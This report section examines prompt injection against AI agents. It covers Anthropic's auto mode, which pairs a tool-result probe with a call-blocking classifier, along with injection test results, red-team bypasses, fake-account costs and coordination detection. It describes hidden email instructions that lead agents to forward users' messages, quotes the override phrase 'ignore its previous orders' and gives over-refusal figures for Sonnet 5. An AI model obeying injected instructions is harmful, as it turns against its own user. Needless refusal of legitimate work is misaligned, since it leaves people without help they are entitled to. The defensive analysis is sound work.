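Bans would be harder to evade if developers knew who their customers were. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted, so someone it bans can't return under an invented name as easily. Vetting every customer of every model would be much more intrusive, and it would do nothing about open-weight models.

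### How auto mode works

A prompt injection makes an honest user's agent act against that user. An attacker might hide a line in an email telling any agent that reads it to forward the user's recent messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. An influence operation could use this method to publish through real people's accounts, though none of the campaigns reported in September 2026 is known to have done so.

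Auto mode, a setting in Claude Code and some of Anthropic's other products, checks for these attacks at two points, and an attack has to get past both. Before the model acts on a tool result, software called a probe scans the result for text that resembles a hidden instruction. When the model writes a tool call, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) blocks the call if it looks dangerous.

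If the probe misses a share *a* of attacks and the classifier misses a share *b* of those that reach it, the share that gets through both is

*a* × *b*

If the probe and the classifier each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both, compared with 10% for either check alone. But if the attacks that fool the probe also tend to fool the classifier, the classifier's miss rate, *b*, will be higher for those attacks than for attacks in general, and more than 1% will get through.

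Anthropic tested auto mode on 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The results below are for models using extended thinking.

| Model | Successful attempts without checks | Successful attempts with auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

For Opus 4.8, about 406 of 1,290 hijacking attempts succeeded without checks, and one succeeded with them. The checks mattered most for the models that were easiest to hijack. The comparison somewhat overstates how much auto mode matters to users, because the tested product, Claude Cowork, always runs the probes. A version with no checks exists only for testing.

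In September, Anthropic ran ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, and the success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 fell from 2.64% to zero. If the 1,100 attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.27%. The real uncertainty is greater, because attempts at the same scenario are likely to resemble each other. The attacks were developed against the older Opus 4.7, so they were not designed to beat Fable 5.1 or auto mode.

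### Attacks that still succeed

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports these results alongside OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Later tests support OpenAI's caution. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) got past auto mode in 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts, although a test commissioned by Anthropic had recorded no successful attacks. An attacker who studies one product can find a weakness that a fixed set of tests doesn't cover.

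Anthropic published evidence of the same problem in its own coding tests, which used software from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks by learning which ones work. A new, stronger version trained on 40 coding scenarios and then had 200 attempts at each. With the probes on, 12.8% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, compared with 56.87% without them. At least one attempt succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

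The 12.8% figure is not auto mode's overall failure rate, because the coding test used the probes that inspect tool results but not the classifier that blocks outgoing calls. Anthropic also considers the test much more favourable to the attacker than real conditions, since an outsider rarely knows the exact task or gets 200 attempts at it. But an attacker who hides an instruction on a popular page gets one attempt at every agent that reads it. If the 12.8% rate held outside the test, the attacker would hijack about 128 of every 1,000 agents that read the page.

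Much of the weakness came from another safeguard, which was meant to prevent hacking but left honest users more exposed to attacks. When a request to Fable 5.1 looks as if it might help with hacking, a separate classifier can pass it to the older Opus 4.8. In the coding test, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and every successful attack was on a request that it answered. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of the attacks on those worked. It may have done so well partly because the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking.

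Other developers' models may be more vulnerable to prompt injection. In a separate Gray Swan test of 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24 and 53% for most of the others. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection, while the public versions of the other companies' models may have had some.

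Protections against prompt injection can help malicious operators too. A campaign's agents read replies from strangers, some of whom may try to take control of the agents or make them reveal their instructions. An operator whose model resists prompt injection is less likely to lose a network that way.

### The price of a fake account

Platforms can ask anyone opening an account for a phone number, an email address or proof of identity. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which researchers at the University of Cambridge launched in December 2025, tracks what online sellers charge to verify a fake account by text message on more than 500 platforms. In the year from mid-2024, the average price was $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. Differences in SIM card prices and purchase rules probably explain much of the gap.

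In the month before national elections, prices rose by 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts. Both services tie accounts closely to phone numbers, so an operation may need local numbers to look convincing. The increase suggests that demand rises before elections, but it doesn't show how many buyers were running influence operations.

At $0.26 each, 10,000 verifications cost $2,600. If only one account in ten then worked, as with those IntelEye bought, verification would cost $2.60 per working account. That price would deter someone who wants to send a million worthless messages more than it would deter a state or a company with a political client. Verification by text message therefore filters out the cheapest abuse but does little to stop a funded campaign.

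In 2024, researchers at the University of Notre Dame tested how eight platforms enforced their rules about bots. They published a harmless test post from an automated account on all of them. Facebook, Instagram and Threads were the hardest, and the researchers succeeded there only after three suspensions. They had little difficulty on X, Reddit and Mastodon.

That test is now old, and publishing one post is far easier than keeping hundreds of accounts open for weeks. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. IntelEye's many dead accounts and the reuse of old accounts on X may mean that new accounts are hard to open, but reusing an old account also avoids any check that a platform applies only at registration. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 earned most of the points even though it had to obtain phone numbers and email addresses, but simulated sellers may be easier to deal with than real ones.

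### Detecting coordination

A platform can also look at what accounts do after they open. Accounts that log in from the same place, post the same links or constantly promote one another may share an operator. The platform can check for these patterns without deciding whether a model wrote a post, which matters less as more ordinary people use AI to write.

In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, agents that knew their teammates re-shared almost only each other's posts. A real platform would easily detect this pattern, though operators may give their agents other ways to support a campaign. Meta says this kind of detection still works against operations that use AI.

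The difficulty is that honest people coordinate too. Volunteers for a candidate may share the same posts within minutes, and the staff of a charity may all log in from one office. Even an accurate detector will flag many of them because influence accounts are a small share of the total. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 100,000 belong to influence operations. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces:

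- 90,000 correct flags
- 999,000 false ones

About eleven of every twelve flagged accounts would belong to people who had done nothing wrong. A platform that banned them all would do more damage to its users than to the operations. It can instead use the flag to choose accounts for closer review, or temporarily stop recommending their posts. A slower response gives a campaign more time, but it harms a wrongly flagged user much less than a ban.

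### Users who test suspected bots

Some users try to expose bots by replying to a suspicious account with an instruction, such as to ignore its previous orders and write a poem. If the account posts a poem, they treat it as proof that a language model is writing the replies. This harmless use of prompt injection requires no access to a platform's private data.

A poem does not prove that a model wrote the reply, because people sometimes play along as a joke and anyone can fake a screenshot. Even if a model wrote it, the account might belong to a business with an automated assistant or to an openly labelled AI agent like MJ Rathbun. Showing that software wrote a post does not show who runs the account or whether it is part of a hidden network.

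A normal reply proves even less. The Bangladeshi network scheduled its videos and may never have fed viewers' comments to a model, in which case an instruction in the comments would have had no effect. An agent that reads replies may also ignore the instruction. As models become more resistant to prompt injection, this test will probably expose fewer agents. The size of that effect is uncertain, because Gray Swan's attacks were requests for harmful actions, and a model that refuses to leak private messages might still follow a harmless instruction to write a poem.

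Users can report such replies to the platform, which can compare them with login records and links to other accounts. Replying repeatedly in public can help a suspicious post spread.

### Costs for legitimate users

Stricter refusals can make an agent less useful for legitimate work. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused acceptable ones more often. In Anthropic's July results, Sonnet 5 helped with 91.55% of legitimate security requests and Opus 5 with 99.82%, or about one failure in 12 requests compared with one in 550. The gap was smaller in the September version of the test, so part of the July gap came from the test itself.

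Classifiers have similar drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers on Fable 5.1 will block some harmless work because it chose a wide safety margin. A programmer whose request goes to an older model may also get a worse answer. Human approval is slow, and a person who has to confirm every step may save little time by using an agent.

Platform rules can block automation that nobody objects to. A town that sends flood warnings needs to post many times in an hour, which a strict limit would prevent. Small organisations often use software to publish the same notice on several accounts, which can look like coordination. Exemptions for known public bodies would help the town but not a new residents' group. Platforms could let accounts declare that they are automated, though someone running an influence operation would have no reason to declare honestly.

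Monitoring also reduces privacy. The transcripts in Anthropic's search came largely from its own tests and training, but the same methods can be used to examine what customers write to a model. An agent's log may contain even more private information, because it includes what the agent read as well as what it wrote. For example, the log of an agent that manages email can contain messages from people who never agreed to use AI. Keeping detailed logs for a short time, and only basic records of actions for longer, would reduce this risk, but an investigator who discovers an operation a year later would have less evidence.

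Identity checks could limit fake accounts more than any other safeguard, but they could also do the most harm to anonymous speech. A government critic may need an account that nobody can connect to their legal name. If a platform holds the critic's passport or phone number, a thief could steal the record or a government could demand it. Critics without a safe phone number may give up on having an account, while a well-funded operator can buy another account.

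A platform could accept proof that each account belongs to a different person without learning who that person is. This would make it harder for one operator to pose as a thousand people, and critics could stay anonymous. But people could sell or lend their proofs, so the platform would still need to watch for coordination. Someone would have to issue the proofs, and anyone the issuer refused would lose access to the platform.
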